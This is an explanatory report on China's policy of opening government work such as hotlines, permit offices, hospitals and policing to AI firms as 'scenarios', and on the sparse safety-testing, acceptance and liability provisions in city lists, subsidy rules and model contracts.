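# How China opens government work to AI firms, and what this means for AI safety testing

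## What does it mean to open a "scenario" to AI firms?

In September 2025 the government of Shandong, a province in eastern China, published a list of 50 openings for new technology, 15 of them in public settings. For one of them, forest-fire protection in Pingyin county, the province was looking for a firm with a suitable "smart" system.

Chinese officials call this kind of opening a scenario (应用场景), meaning a specific real task or setting where people try out a new technology and later use it at scale. A scenario list is a public catalogue of such tasks, usually with a contact for interested firms. The Shandong case comes from *以场景之势 聚创新之力* (2026), a study by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) of how Chinese cities develop scenarios. CAICT is a state research institute that also tests AI models. It counted more than 100 cities and industrial parks that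 issued scenario policies or lists between 2023 and 2025, and 65 per cent of the new policies date from 2025. Of the urban scenarios it examined, 38 per cent involved services for residents and 31 per cent involved city governance.

Firms can use drones, robots or satellite navigation in a scenario as well as AI, and many scenarios are in factories, ports and mines. Others are inside the state, in hotlines, permit offices, police work, courts and public hospitals. The people affected there are residents with a claim or a complaint, who usually cannot go to another provider.

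### A customer in place of a grant

Governments that want an AI industry often pay for its inputs, through research grants or cheap computing power. Demand-side policy instead supports the industry by creating users and buyers for it. The city of Wuxi, near Shanghai, told its departments and public institutions to reserve at least 30 per cent of their yearly goods-purchasing budget for scenarios, according to CAICT.

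A grant might pay a young firm to build a tool that checks permit applications, whereas a scenario puts the tool in a permit office. There the firm gets real applications, complaints from staff when the tool misreads them, and a first customer to show to the next city. In practice, local governments combine the two. Anhui province offers up to 10 million yuan to firms that take on an AI scenario project, along with first purchases of the product and subsidised computing. Beijing's Haidian district will cover up to the whole budget of a public scenario in advance, and up to 30 per cent for a commercial one.

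Some scenarios are ordinary purchases of a finished product. Others are deployment testbeds, live public settings in which a firm's system does real work while the firm is still developing it. CAICT describes city scenarios as both a real proving ground and a way into the market. A traditional smart-city project, it says, went through planning and construction and ended with acceptance, the inspection at which the client approves the work or sends it back. The scenario model replaces that sequence with a cycle of validation, feedback and revision. For frontier technologies such as humanoid robots, CAICT writes of cities no longer waiting for a technology to mature before they use it.

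That is a sensible way to improve a product, but it removes the one fixed point at which somebody had to decide whether the system was good enough, unless the parties restore it.

*北京市关于推进场景创新开放加快智慧城市产业发展的若干措施*, a set of measures for the smart-city industry from the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology, sets out the steps for opening a scenario. Public bodies submit problems they want solved, and the city turns them into a list. The body opening the scenario then meets possible suppliers and picks one. Together they agree on a plan, goals for each stage and the standards for verifying the result, and the supplier starts work. The procedure does not include an outside tester.

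### The bodies involved, and a word with two meanings

The State Council, China's central government, sets this kind of policy in documents called "opinions" (意见), which are not statutes. It uses them to set a direction and leaves most of the detail to ministries and local governments. Its secretariat, the General Office, issues some of them on its behalf.

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning ministry, coordinates the national drive to adopt AI. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes and regulates the technology industry. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of online content, data and generative AI. So different bodies lead the adoption drive and regulate the models. Local governments own most of the scenarios a firm would want to enter, since they run the hotlines, the permit counters and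 many of the hospitals.

The Chinese word 安全 means both safety (protection from accidental harm) and security (protection from deliberate harm). The State Council (2025) uses it in its opinions on the "AI Plus" initiative when discussing workplace accidents, public security, national security and the flaws of AI models. The English translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, note that they chose "safety", "security" or both at their discretion. An official call for a 安全 assessment could therefore mean checking for forbidden political content, leaks of personal data, weak defences against hackers, or a system that gives sick people bad advice.

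### Lists and opportunities: the 2022 opinions

Scenarios became national AI policy in China in the summer of 2022, when the Ministry of Science and Technology and five other ministries jointly issued the *Guiding Opinions on Accelerating Scenario Innovation* (2022). The *Guiding Opinions* defined scenario innovation as a process that starts from the creative use of new technology, is guided by the link between supply and demand, and leads to better technology and fast industrial growth. According to the document, China already had the technology, data and computing power but had not opened enough scenarios.

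The ministries therefore encouraged local governments, leading firms and industry associations to regularly collect, select and publish lists of scenarios, and to bring suppliers and users together at conferences and competitions. They wanted the state to nurture AI firms less by "providing policies" and "providing projects" and more by "providing opportunities". Shaanxi province's Development and Reform Commission later shortened the slogan to a move from giving policies to giving opportunities. Under the 2022 opinions, firms were to lead even in proposing and designing scenarios, with the government guiding them.

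Opening scenarios was meant to support research as much as sales. Xing Huaibin, a planning official at the science ministry, argued that demand from real users and technical development would drive each other, and that this would become an effective way to advance AI research. Xing was speaking in Xinhua's *科技部等六部门发文以场景创新推动人工智能发展看点解析* (2022), the state news agency's interview with the policy's drafters.

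Much of the 2022 document concerns industry, from rubber tapping to container ports. But the ministries also named "city brains" (platforms that pool a city's data to help run it), clinical decision support, smart hospitals and online government services in villages. Within days, the science ministry chose ten types of demonstration scenario, listed in Xinhua's *科技部首批支持建设十个人工智能示范应用场景* (2022). About seven are commercial, such as smart mines and supply chains. The list also includes education, medical diagnosis and treatment, and "smart courts". Local science departments were to nominate projects, and the ministry would review them and publicise those that met its standard.

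The Ministry of Science and Technology and its five partner ministries also kept older forms of support, encouraging local governments to lower computing costs for AI firms with vouchers and shared facilities, and asking banks and investors for long-term funding. Their brief remarks on protection mostly concerned personal information, trade secrets and important industrial data. They did not ask anybody to test an AI system for errors or harm before a public office relied on it. This gap may stand out more now than it did in July 2022, before ChatGPT existed, when most of the systems in question did one narrow job, such as reading a scan or counting cars.

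### What the 70 and 90 per cent targets count

The State Council published its "AI Plus" opinions on 26 August 2025. The programme runs to 2035 and covers science, industry, consumption, public wellbeing, governance and international cooperation. It aims for an adoption rate of over 70 per cent by 2027 and over 90 per cent by 2030, figures that officials have repeated ever since.

In the State Council's Chinese text (2025), these figures are the adoption rate (普及率) of "new-generation smart terminals, agents and other applications", not the share of firms or public offices that use AI. Smart terminals are devices, and elsewhere in the document the State Council gives connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, smart-home equipment and wearables as examples. An AI agent is a system that goes beyond answering questions to plan and carry out tasks with software tools. The State Council did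 not specify the denominator, so the 90 per cent could refer to people, households, firms or products sold. If phones count, as they seem to, China might reach the target without any permit office using AI.

The State Council set no percentage for government itself, saying only that it wants AI's role in public governance "significantly enhanced" by 2027. Local governments have still copied the headline number. The Chongqing municipal government's AI plan for the years to 2030, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划* (2026), adopts the goal of more than 90 per cent in nearly the same words.

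The passages on governance name more specific uses. The State Council wants AI in government services to identify what people need, plan services before people request them, and handle paperwork from start to finish. It also wants AI used in public tendering, disaster response, policing and the control of online content. It calls for "safe, steady, and orderly" use of AI in government affairs, a caution it does not attach to most of the industrial goals.

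The State Council also asked for evaluations of how open scenarios are, incentives for opening them, and better "fault tolerance", which in Chinese administrative language means rules that excuse people whose honest experiments go wrong. An official who opens an office to an AI firm can therefore expect credit for doing so and some protection if it fails. This is reasonable, since cautious bureaucracies will otherwise try nothing, but it gives officials less reason to check a product carefully first.

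In a separate clause on risk, the State Council named opaque models, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and algorithmic bias, and called for forward-looking assessment, monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. It also promised to "optimize" the existing system of security assessment and filing. It gave numbers and dates for adoption, but not for any of these measures.

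### The November 2025 opinions

On 2 November 2025, the State Council's General Office adopted implementation opinions devoted to opening scenarios and applying them at scale. Global Trade Alert's *Guidelines on accelerating the openness of scenarios* (2025), an entry in a trade policy database, classifies the measure as state aid. That is a fair description of demand-side policy from a competitor's point of view.

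The General Office defined a scenario as a concrete situation for systematically validating the industrial use of new technologies, products and forms of business, together with the infrastructure, business models and policies that go with them. Xinhua's *China unveils guideline to accelerate creation of scenarios for new tech, products* (2025), the official English summary, describes scenarios more simply as situations for testing. The Chinese definition is narrower than "testing" might suggest, because it concerns whether a technology can work and spread as an industry. A public body may also check for harm to residents in the same trial, but the definition does not require it.

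The document covers 22 fields in five areas. Shanghai Weekly Bulletin (2025), a city government newsletter, lists the areas: emerging sectors, industrial upgrading, key industries, social governance and public services, and people's livelihoods. The intention is that a technical breakthrough is validated in a scenario, then applied in industry, and finally used to upgrade whole systems. Lin (2025), writing in the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, described three sizes of scenario: very large ones that combine many uses, ones that span a single sector, and small ones aimed at a specific valuable problem. An AI system for one permit counter would be a small scenario.

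At a briefing on 10 November, Li Chunlin, deputy head of the NDRC, presented the opinions as the first systematic national policy on scenarios. Xinhua's *China taps potential of new tech application scenarios to boost economic growth* (2025) reports Li's view that scenarios have become key resources for innovation. According to Lin, Li also called them an "experimental field" for innovation and a "touchstone" for institutional reform.

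The reform Li meant includes changing old rules. The government plans to revise outdated regulations so that firms can innovate more easily, Sun (2025) reported for the state broadcaster CGTN in *China to use real-world 'scenarios' to help grow new technologies*. According to CAICT, officials can adjust or set aside an existing rule for one scenario within a limited area and period, then extend the change if the trial goes well. Trials can also lead to new rules that tighten control. When Beijing opened 60 square kilometres of roads to self-driving cars in its Yizhuang district, the trial led to what CAICT calls the country's first data-security measures for a pilot zone of connected vehicles.

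The official accounts contain much less about safety and liability. Neither Xinhua's summary nor the reports by Sun and Lin mention a safety test before use or a rule on who pays when a system causes damage. Press reports leave things out, so this is weak evidence about the opinions themselves. Local plans for carrying out the opinions give a somewhat better idea. The Beijing municipal government's plan, *北京市加快推动场景培育和开放应用工作方案*, lists "safe and orderly" among its principles, but its goals for 2028 are all counts: at least 15 national-level landmark scenarios, at least 100 at city level, and at least 200 new technologies and products in real use.

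Hefei, the capital of Anhui, has addressed liability more firmly. Under its plan for 2025 to 2027, a large company that is the first to try a new scenario in a key industry can receive around a million yuan, and the authorities may exempt it from liability if something goes wrong. According to CAICT's summary, this is meant to help companies that dare not or will not try new products. Hefei also introduced risk assessments and set up laboratories where start-ups can run long tests under real conditions. The exemption is an example of "fault tolerance" in a written policy, though it is for companies and does not mention government offices.

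### From pilots to pilot bases and city government

The central government then moved from general encouragement to selecting projects. In March 2026 the NDRC and three other departments invited applications for 100 landmark scenarios across the country, and asked government bodies, state-owned firms and public institutions to be the first to open scenarios. State-owned firms under central control had already built more than 800 AI scenarios by late 2025, an official of the commission that supervises them told Lin.

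China has also built pilot bases (中试基地), which are state-backed facilities where developers validate AI applications before wide use. The State Council called for national pilot bases in the AI Plus opinions, and more than 30 existed by December 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026). The bases open scenarios to developers, validate the solutions and turn the results into standards, to make AI cheaper and easier for companies to adopt. The company Inspur Yunzhou is building one in Jinan for industrial software, with 20 demonstration scenarios planned.

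In principle, a pilot base is a good place to catch dangerous faults, because mistakes there don't reach residents. Whether staff catch them depends on what they measure. The NDRC's priorities for the bases are manufacturing, energy, transport and healthcare, and only healthcare overlaps much with public services. The Jinan team describes its task as making software more usable and more intelligent.

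The same Xinhua report says AI's overall "penetration rate" in China's key industries has passed 80 per cent, according to the NDRC. Xinhua does not define the rate or name the industries. The figure could count companies that use any AI tool at all, or it could weight them by output. It also does not measure progress towards the 90 per cent target, which concerns devices, agents and similar applications. The figure is plausible evidence that AI is common in Chinese industry, but it does not show how many government offices use AI or how deeply they depend on it.

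In that report, Zhu Keli, an economist at the China Institute of New Economy, expects mining, energy, manufacturing and logistics to adopt AI first, because their problems are clear and the gains are easy to measure. Zhu favors moving steadily, without rushing, in education, healthcare and public governance.

The next day, 2 December 2026, nine departments led by the housing ministry issued guidelines on "AI plus urban governance" (Ministry of Housing and Urban-Rural Development, 2026). The guidelines cover much more than infrastructure such as traffic lights and water pipes. In government services, they call for AI to receive applications, review the required documents, check their content and flag risks, and for residents to get forms that are largely filled in automatically. In public safety, AI is to help analyse cases and incidents. Cities are to merge data across departments, including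 data on public order, and should have a set of advanced "urban governance agents" by 2030.

The ministry wants those agents to be 自主可控, roughly "independent and controllable". The phrase normally refers to independence from foreign suppliers, not to operators' ability to stop an agent that misbehaves.

The guidelines also give local governments more reason to open scenarios. Wang (2026) reported for Xinhua, in *我国将实施“人工智能+城市治理”行动*, that local governments are to offer more scenarios and that the results of high-value ones will count in official evaluations. Venture funds and private capital may help develop and run the scenarios. The housing ministry will set up pilot cities and pilot-scale testing facilities for urban governance, and Xinhua's *China seeks to empower urban governance with AI* (2026) lists new industries and markets among the intended results. The programme therefore aims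 both to improve city services and to expand the AI industry, and the same officials are responsible for both.

### Filing, pre-launch testing and safety evaluation

Chinese documents use words like "assessment", "validation" and "testing" for quite different activities. Suppose a district government wants its permit office to use an assistant that runs on a large AI model.

Filing (备案) is the registration of a generative AI service with the cyberspace authorities after a security assessment. It concerns the service a company offers, so the authorities can complete it before anyone considers using the service in the permit office. A registered service may still misread the district's forms.

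Pre-launch testing means checking this particular assistant, connected to this office's databases, before anyone relies on it. The checks would cover whether it rejects valid applications, whether it shows one applicant's documents to another, and whether staff notice when it is wrong. The verification standards that a Beijing office agrees with its supplier could serve as such a test if the two sides include errors and harms in them and apply them before the public depends on the system. If the standards cover only speed and the share of requests handled, the assistant can pass despite its worst faults.

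A safety evaluation systematically measures the harm a system could do, including through errors, misuse and loss of control. For the most severe harms, known as frontier risks, it tests whether a highly capable model would help someone build a weapon or mount a cyberattack, or would escape human control. A perfect score on permit forms is no evidence about any of this. The district could hardly run such tests itself, because they require close access to the underlying model and specialists who know what to look for, and a developer or national institute is more likely to have both than a permit office.

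## How do Chinese cities offer their offices to AI firms?

In Xiamen and Shenzhen, two coastal cities in southern China, each city's data bureau is responsible for its shared databases and online services. The bureau asks other departments what they want AI to do and publishes some of the answers, with a contact for each. Firms then get in touch. A department that likes a proposal runs a pilot or signs a contract, and if the system does well, the city promotes it to other offices and other cities.

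Public documents cover the first half of this process well but provide much less detail about the second half, when someone chooses a firm, pays it, gives it data and decides whether its system is good enough.

### Collecting and publishing the tasks

In 2026, before a technology conference called the Digital China Summit, Fujian's data administration wrote to provincial departments and city data bureaus. It asked them to find tasks in government services, industry, public welfare and social governance that they could open to firms, then check the entries and send them in. Each city was to recommend 8 to 15 items of each type. Because of this quota, some departments may look for a task to submit even when they have no pressing problem to solve.

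Quanzhou, another Fujian city, also considered how soon a task would produce results. In *泉州市深度求索（DeepSeek）赋能政务提效与产业升级工作方案* (2025), its plan for using the Chinese model DeepSeek, the Digital Quanzhou leading group office told departments to start where the groundwork was solid and results would show quickly. The plan dates from 20 March 2025, and the pilot stage ended that September. Six months is long enough to find out whether a tool saves staff time, but a rare, serious error might not appear in that period.

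The data bureau then publishes its selection. Guangzhou's 2025 list, *2025年数字广州建设场景机会清单（第一批）*, gives the task, the department, a description and a contact. It includes both AI projects and ordinary digital ones, such as data encryption. Nanjing presented its first list of government AI needs in June 2026, as Liu (2026) reported in *南京发布首批政务AI场景需求*. Shenzhen now publishes its list in instalments, with three planned for 2026, and its Futian district alone has released 1,044 scenarios, according to Song, Lin and Dang (2026) in *43类数智员工上岗 深圳福田让AI走进政务一线*.

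Shenzhen's first instalment of 2026 has 15 scenarios. *深圳发布15个政务领域人工智能应用场景 人机协同服务新形态将不断涌现* (Fan, 2026) describes an agent for work-injury claims, an assistant for assessing teachers' professional titles, and a traffic police system that rates the risk posed by electric-bike riders. Longgang district wants robot dogs to patrol its offices and escort confidential documents. For one project, a 24-hour telephone assistant, the city plans for human staff to take over when questions are too complex.

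### Xiamen's 110 opportunities

A notice dated 18 March 2025 introduces Xiamen City Data Administration's *List of Artificial Intelligence Application Scenario Opportunities* (2025). It announces 110 opportunities from 16 city departments and 18 district ones, although the list has 114 numbered rows. For each task, the department filled in "core requirements" and "expected results", so it had an obvious place to state how accurate the system should be.

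Many of the tasks are mundane. The botanical garden wants a machine to skim rubbish off its lakes, the agricultural technology centre wants help growing tomatoes, and several departments want a chatbot that answers questions overnight. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the list, considered most of the uses innocuous but identified several for surveillance or predictive policing.

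In one of those, Huli district wants to combine police, transport and community data to predict the movements of "persons of concern" and generate plans for watching them. The district hopes for more accurate warnings of "mass incidents", the official term for protests and other group unrest. It gives no accuracy figure and makes no provision for people the system wrongly flags.

Only two Xiamen entries set an accuracy figure. The city's health commission wants a triage system, which would assign patients to a department or priority level, to be right more than 90 per cent of the time. A system that meets this target could still misdirect almost one patient in ten. Sending someone with a sprained ankle to the emergency room wastes a doctor's time, but sending someone with a heart attack to the ordinary queue may kill them. The commission also wants fewer non-urgent patients using emergency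 resources, and a system can achieve that by rating more people as non-urgent. The entry sets no separate limit on missed emergencies, which would guard against this.

The other figure comes from Tong'an district, where the government service centre wants AI to check applications and warn staff when an approval may be wrong. The centre expects accuracy above 80 per cent. If officials wrongly approved 5 applications in every 100, a tool that never gave a warning would be 95 per cent accurate and would meet this target without catching any mistakes.

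The departments also differ in how much they leave to people. Haicang district's statistics bureau wants software to check companies' materials first and professional staff to do the final review. Tong'an's environment bureau wants AI to judge whether night-time construction is necessary and to "make review and approval decisions", and does not mention a human reviewer.

### Shenzhen's 50 entries

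Shenzhen's list of 50 government scenarios is undated, but its opening entries also appear in the city's fifth "City + AI" collection, *“城市+AI”应用场景清单（第五批）*. The entries are longer than Xiamen's, typically a paragraph describing a problem, a technical approach, the expected benefits and the prospects for use elsewhere. Counting what the 50 entries contain gives a fairly clear idea of the departments' priorities.

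| What the entry contains | Entries out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Other places or offices that could use the system | 50 |
| A goal for speed, efficiency or cost, with a figure or time scale | 10 |
| A numerical goal for accuracy | 1 |
| A safety test | 0 |
| A condition for stopping or withdrawing the system | 0 |

The count of speed and cost goals would be 11 if it included a robot service meant to put government help within 15 minutes of businesses. The only accuracy goal is the transport bureau's, which is to identify vehicles correctly 92 per cent of the time in rain and fog.

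Many other departments want accuracy but don't specify how often the system may be wrong. The police want an assistant that helps emergency call-takers fill in forms and send officers to the right place, even when the caller speaks a dialect or has a weak signal. The civil affairs bureau wants AI to form hypotheses and draft reports for child-protection assessments. A mistake in either task could leave someone in danger.

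Shenzhen's water bureau wants AI to control aeration and chemical doses at sewage treatment plants, cutting energy and chemical use by 5 to 10 per cent. The discharged water must still meet the standard, which is the closest thing to a safety condition in these offers. The bureau does not say when operators should take back control.

Departments can set numerical accuracy goals in these lists. In the fourth "City + AI" list, *“城市+AI”应用场景清单（第四批）*, Shenzhen's data bureau asked for a government-services assistant that answered correctly more than 90 per cent of the time and recognised what users needed in at least 95 per cent of cases.

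### Two minutes in intensive care

In its entry, Peking University Shenzhen Hospital requests a model that reads intensive-care patients' records, extracts the important readings, predicts how each illness will develop, suggests treatment and writes the medical notes. The hospital wants doctors using it to complete the diagnosis, assessment, treatment advice and notes within two minutes. It expects the work to become several times more efficient and foresees the model being used in more than 100 intensive-care units in Shenzhen and more than 10,000 across the country.

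The hospital says it wants to protect critically ill patients from both mistaken and delayed treatment. Speed matters because a delay in intensive care can be fatal, but the two-minute goal measures only speed, so a model could meet it with a wrong diagnosis.

The entry gives no accuracy threshold. A useful one would cover measures such as how often the model misses a deterioration that senior doctors recognise, how often its advice would harm the patient, and how often doctors notice when it is wrong. The last measure matters because the hospital describes the system as an assistant to a doctor, who makes the decision. That safeguard is weaker if the unit has reorganised its work around two-minute answers, leaving doctors little time to go back to the patient's records.

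Two other details of the plan make testing harder. The hospital intends to use quantisation, distillation and compression, which shrink a model so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Shrinking can reduce accuracy, so testers would have to check the small model itself rather than rely on results from the large one. The hospital also has in mind units in hospitals "of different levels". A county hospital may have different patients, older equipment and fewer specialists who could spot bad advice, so good results in a large Shenzhen hospital would not be enough to show how well the system works there.

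In another entry, the city's urban management bureau wants a chatbot that recommends parks, plans visits and reminds people to book, for about 10,000 users on a busy day. The bureau would try the guided-tour function at one botanical garden first, and the other functions could eventually cover more than 1,000 parks. This entry has no accuracy threshold either, but that hardly matters here, because a wrong answer might send a family to a closed park. The bureau can reasonably launch the chatbot and fix it in response to complaints. The two entries have the same layout and about the same level of detail, so a reader could not tell from the form that the other system needs far stricter testing.

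A numerical quality goal does not always help either. Shenzhen People's Hospital wants AI to check scanned pathology slides for blur and other defects in 30 seconds instead of five minutes, and to cut the share that staff must rescan to below 0.5 per cent. But a checker would also reduce rescanning by missing blurred slides.

A state-owned power company in Lianyungang, a city in Jiangsu province, planned to spend 2.2 million yuan on a machine that cleans solar panels and specified that it must recognise dirt with at least 90 per cent accuracy. At the same stage, a hospital set no minimum standard for diagnosing critically ill patients.

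This comparison is a little unfair to the hospital, because a list is only an invitation to firms, and a buyer can set tests later, in the tender (the formal call for bids) or the contract. The hospital may have set demanding tests at those stages, and medical device rules may require others. It is unclear whether its supplier ever had to meet an accuracy threshold.

### Choosing a firm

Xiamen's data administration invited firms and research institutions to take part, but its notice has no deadline, no scoring criteria and no rule for choosing between two firms that want the same task. The notice gives contact details, which make it easy for a firm to pitch its product directly to the department. Under the notice, the department could either hold a competitive tender or give the task to the first firm with a convincing demonstration.

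Nanshan district in Shenzhen chose a more structured method, an open challenge (揭榜挂帅), in which the host publishes a problem and invites capable teams to compete to solve it. The Chinese phrase refers to taking down a posted notice and so accepting command of the job. Nanshan posted ten problems, including school bullying, psychological support for pupils, medical records and eye disease. It described the present situation and the limits of older technology, which gives firms more to work with than a one-line request.

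Firms can also compete for an ordinary public contract. The bidding documents would be the natural place to look for error limits, trial conditions and a right to reject the system. But some projects never go out to bid, because the department is not buying anything.

### Who pays

Neither Xiamen's list nor Shenzhen's has a budget column. Shenzhen has a separate fund, and according to the Hong Kong legislature's research office, Shenzhen has committed up to 50 million yuan a year to open scenarios faster.

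The Shenzhen Government Services and Data Administration's *2025年深圳市政务人工智能开放场景应用专项资金申请指南* (2025), the fund's application guide, sets out the terms. A firm develops a product for a published scenario, gets it into real use and then applies for a subsidy or reward. The highest-scoring products can earn up to 5 million yuan each, and those in lower tiers up to 3 million or 1 million. No applicant can receive more than 10 million yuan a year. The development work must fall outside government investment and government purchasing, so the firm bears the initial cost and risk, and the product need not go through a tender.

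This arrangement is cheap for the department, which can try a system developed at the firm's expense. It also gives the firm a strong reason to get the product into use before the deadline. For the 2025 round, the scenario had to date from the 12 months to 30 October 2025 and firms had to apply in November, so a firm that answered one of the last scenarios had only weeks to get its product into use.

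The bureau requires a firm to submit, with its claim, a performance test report and a safety test report from qualified third parties. Neither city's list contains a similar requirement. The requirement matters somewhat because a firm that expects to claim must find and pay a tester. The bureau also plans expert review, an audit and, where necessary, a site visit.

The weakness is that the firm submits the reports when it asks for money, by which time the product must already be in use. A department could insist on seeing them before launch, but the guide does not require it to. The bureau also does not specify what the safety test should cover. Because 安全 can mean either "safety" or "security", a firm might submit a check for software vulnerabilities, which would not measure how often the system gives residents wrong advice.

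The bureau treats the reports as possible evidence that a product is feasible, which it defines as useful, novel and potentially suitable for wider use. The application form, *2025年深圳市政务人工智能开放场景应用专项资金申请书* (2025), has yes-or-no boxes for whether the product has obtained each report. Reviewers can still read the attached reports and give the product a lower score, but the guide does not require them to reject products that fall below a set safety score.

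The department that hosted the system must also supply a stamped user report. The bureau wants the report to cover the problems solved, how well the system met the department's needs, the range of users, the results and user satisfaction. It does not ask for a count of errors, complaints or decisions that staff had to reverse. The department may have proposed the task itself, and will probably be reluctant to describe a failure.

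### Data, ownership and liability

The two lists do not specify what data a firm may use, who will own the system or who pays for harm. A guide with a model contract, published by the Beijing Lawyers Association on 26 October 2025, shows how parties might handle these questions. The association drew on the Beijing justice bureau's work on a model for administrative reconsideration, the procedure for asking the authorities to review an official decision. The guide and contract are non-binding recommendations from lawyers, and what Xiamen or Shenzhen signed may differ.

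The lawyers advise that a firm may not access, keep, use or share a public body's data without that body's consent. The firm should process the data inside China, and when the contract ends it must return or delete the original data and every backup. If the firm wants to use what people type into the system, it needs their permission and must give them an easy way to opt out of training.

However, if a firm has trained its model on ten years of complaints, deleting the files does not remove what the model learned from them. Ownership of the model therefore matters as much as the deletion clause, and the contract leaves ownership to negotiation. The parties can give the new intellectual property to one side, own it jointly or divide it into shares. Each party keeps what it brought to the project.

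If the city and the firm share ownership of new intellectual property, neither may use, license or transfer it without the other's written consent. A city could withhold consent to stop a firm from selling a weak system elsewhere. A firm that hopes to sell to 10,000 hospitals would presumably rather own the model outright.

The association's contract has four stages of approval. Experts first review the design documents. The firm then completes the system and puts it online, and the public body arranges a first acceptance review. The system next has a trial run in the intended setting, during which the firm makes improvements, before the final acceptance. "Online" could mean a test version for staff, but the template does not rule out exposing residents to an unapproved system.

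The guide advises the parties to agree on technical standards and measures for acceptance. The contract's task table has columns for the scenario, the functions and the deliverables, but the parties must add any error limits themselves. Under another clause, the work counts as accepted if the public body fails to organise a review or raises no objection within a reasonable time. This protects the firm from endless delays by the client, but it also means that a medical or police system could pass because an overworked office did nothing.

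A party that breaches the contract must correct the problem once the other side complains. If it does not, the other side can end the contract and seek redress. The firm bears the cost if its product infringes somebody's intellectual property. The contract treats hacking and computer viruses as force majeure, meaning events beyond the parties' control that can excuse a failure to perform.

No clause in the contract covers harm to the public. If an assistant wrongly tells a disabled resident that she does not qualify for a benefit, and she loses a year's payments, she may still have a claim under general law. But the public body and the firm have not agreed which of them would pay. The public body could blame the firm for the bad answer, and the firm could blame the public body for relying on it.

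Elsewhere in the guide, the lawyers advise public bodies to examine whether generative AI is necessary, suitable and safe for a task before using it. They also recommend staff to monitor the output, a complaints channel, a new safety assessment after any major update, and stronger protection in fields such as public safety, medical information and counselling. This advice is sensible, and a city that followed it would fill many of the gaps in the scenario lists, but it is not binding.

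### What each side gains

Firms have long seen government as a promising source of data. CAICT's *Research Report on Governance Modernization in the Digital Age* (2023) put government data at more than three quarters of China's data resources and called it "ample base fuel" for training large models. Under terms like those of the Beijing lawyers, a firm could train on this data only with the public body's consent, but it would still get feedback from handling real cases.

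The other rewards are money and a reference customer, an early client whose name reassures later ones. In 2023 CAICT counted at least 56 suppliers of large models with products in Chinese government, 15 of which had registered models. In a market that crowded, a report with an official stamp from a Shenzhen department is useful for selling to other clients.

Cities mainly want more capacity. Calls to Beijing's 12345 public hotline rose from 11 million in 2020 to almost 76 million in 2022, according to the same CAICT report, and 88 per cent of the 2022 calls were simple enquiries. Demand may have been unusually high that year because of the pandemic, but an assistant that handled only the simple enquiries well would still save a great deal of work. It would also have to recognise the other calls, about nine million in 2022, and pass them to a person.

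Shenzhen also gets an industrial benefit, because its fund is open only to organisations that do AI work in the city. Its officials therefore have reason to want local products to sell elsewhere, which helps explain why all 50 entries in its list mention possible wider use.

### Copying a system elsewhere

How easily other offices can adopt a system depends partly on how the supplier built it. In a December 2025 report on government AI agents, CAICT and Peking University distinguish standard software platforms, models that a department connects to its existing software, and custom-made services. Standard platforms are the easiest to resell, while a custom-made service may fit its first office closely but need much more work for the next.

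Shenzhen's labour bureau expects its dispute-advice system to need only local adaptation before other provinces can use it. The city's environment bureau believes other cities could copy its pollution-tracing tool without complex changes. But another province may have different procedures, employers and local rules, and advice that is correct in Shenzhen could cause a worker elsewhere to lose a valid claim. A city that adopts the system would need to test the adapted version on its own cases. Shenzhen would probably give that city a report that officials found the product useful, with an error rate only if someone in Shenzhen had chosen to measure one.

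## What safety requirements apply before launch?

In China, a firm often has to register a chatbot with the cyberspace authorities before offering it to the public. It may not have to register the same model before supplying it to officials who decide benefit claims, because the main rules on generative AI cover services to the public.

China has no general AI law. In July 2026 the NDRC was still promising to speed up work on one, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). Safety requirements therefore come from several kinds of document. Statutes have the greatest legal force, followed by State Council regulations and then rules from ministries and agencies. Recommended standards, guidelines and opinions have the least force and carry no penalties of their own.

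The Chinese central government's main agency rule is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Providers who register under it can test their models against the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). For government offices, the Cyberspace Administration of China and the National Development and Reform Commission jointly issued the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025). Opinions on AI agents followed in May 2026. The technology policy site Geopolitechs translated them in *China's first policy framework for AI agents*.

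| Rule, by legal force | Who must act | Duty before launch | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, amended 2025 | Network operators | General network security, no specific AI test | Cyberspace authorities, police and others | Fines of up to 10 million yuan |
| Medical device regulations | Makers of devices, including some software | Registration of medium- and high-risk products | Medical products regulators | Confiscation and fines |
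| Interim Measures | Providers of generative AI to the public | Security assessment and filing, for services that can influence opinion | CAC and local cyberspace offices | Warnings, correction orders, suspension, or penalties under other laws |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Providers, especially those that file | Tests of training data and answers | The provider or an outside tester | None of its own |
| October 2025 guidelines | Government departments | Testing of the system and its data | Not specified | None of their own |
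| May 2026 agent opinions | Regulators | Filing and testing in sensitive sectors, under existing rules | CAC and sector regulators | None of their own |

### Filing a service for the public

The Interim Measures, which CAC and six other bodies issued in July 2023, took effect that August. Anyone who offers generative AI to the public counts as a provider, including a company that sells access through a programming interface. Providers must use lawful training data, protect what users type, handle complaints and take effective measures to make the output more accurate.

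Only providers whose service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" face a check before launch. They must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithm with the authorities. China's earlier rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media have the same trigger, as the lawyers Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026) explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*. This trigger reflects a concern with what large numbers of people read and pass on, which is a different problem from a chatbot giving one person bad advice about a pension.

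Providers that break the Measures face penalties under the laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws set no penalty, the authorities can issue a warning, order a correction and, in serious cases, suspend the service. They can also inspect a service and make the provider explain its training data and algorithms.

By 31 October 2026, providers had filed 1,245 services, according to CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications had registered with local cyberspace offices, a separate process for applications that use a model already on file. A city chatbot built on a commercial model would probably belong to this second group.

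Applications already online must display the model's name and its filing or registration number. In its notice, CAC does not mention a new test of the finished application. A resident can therefore find out that a city chatbot uses a filed or registered model, but not whether anyone checked the chatbot against the city's benefit rules.

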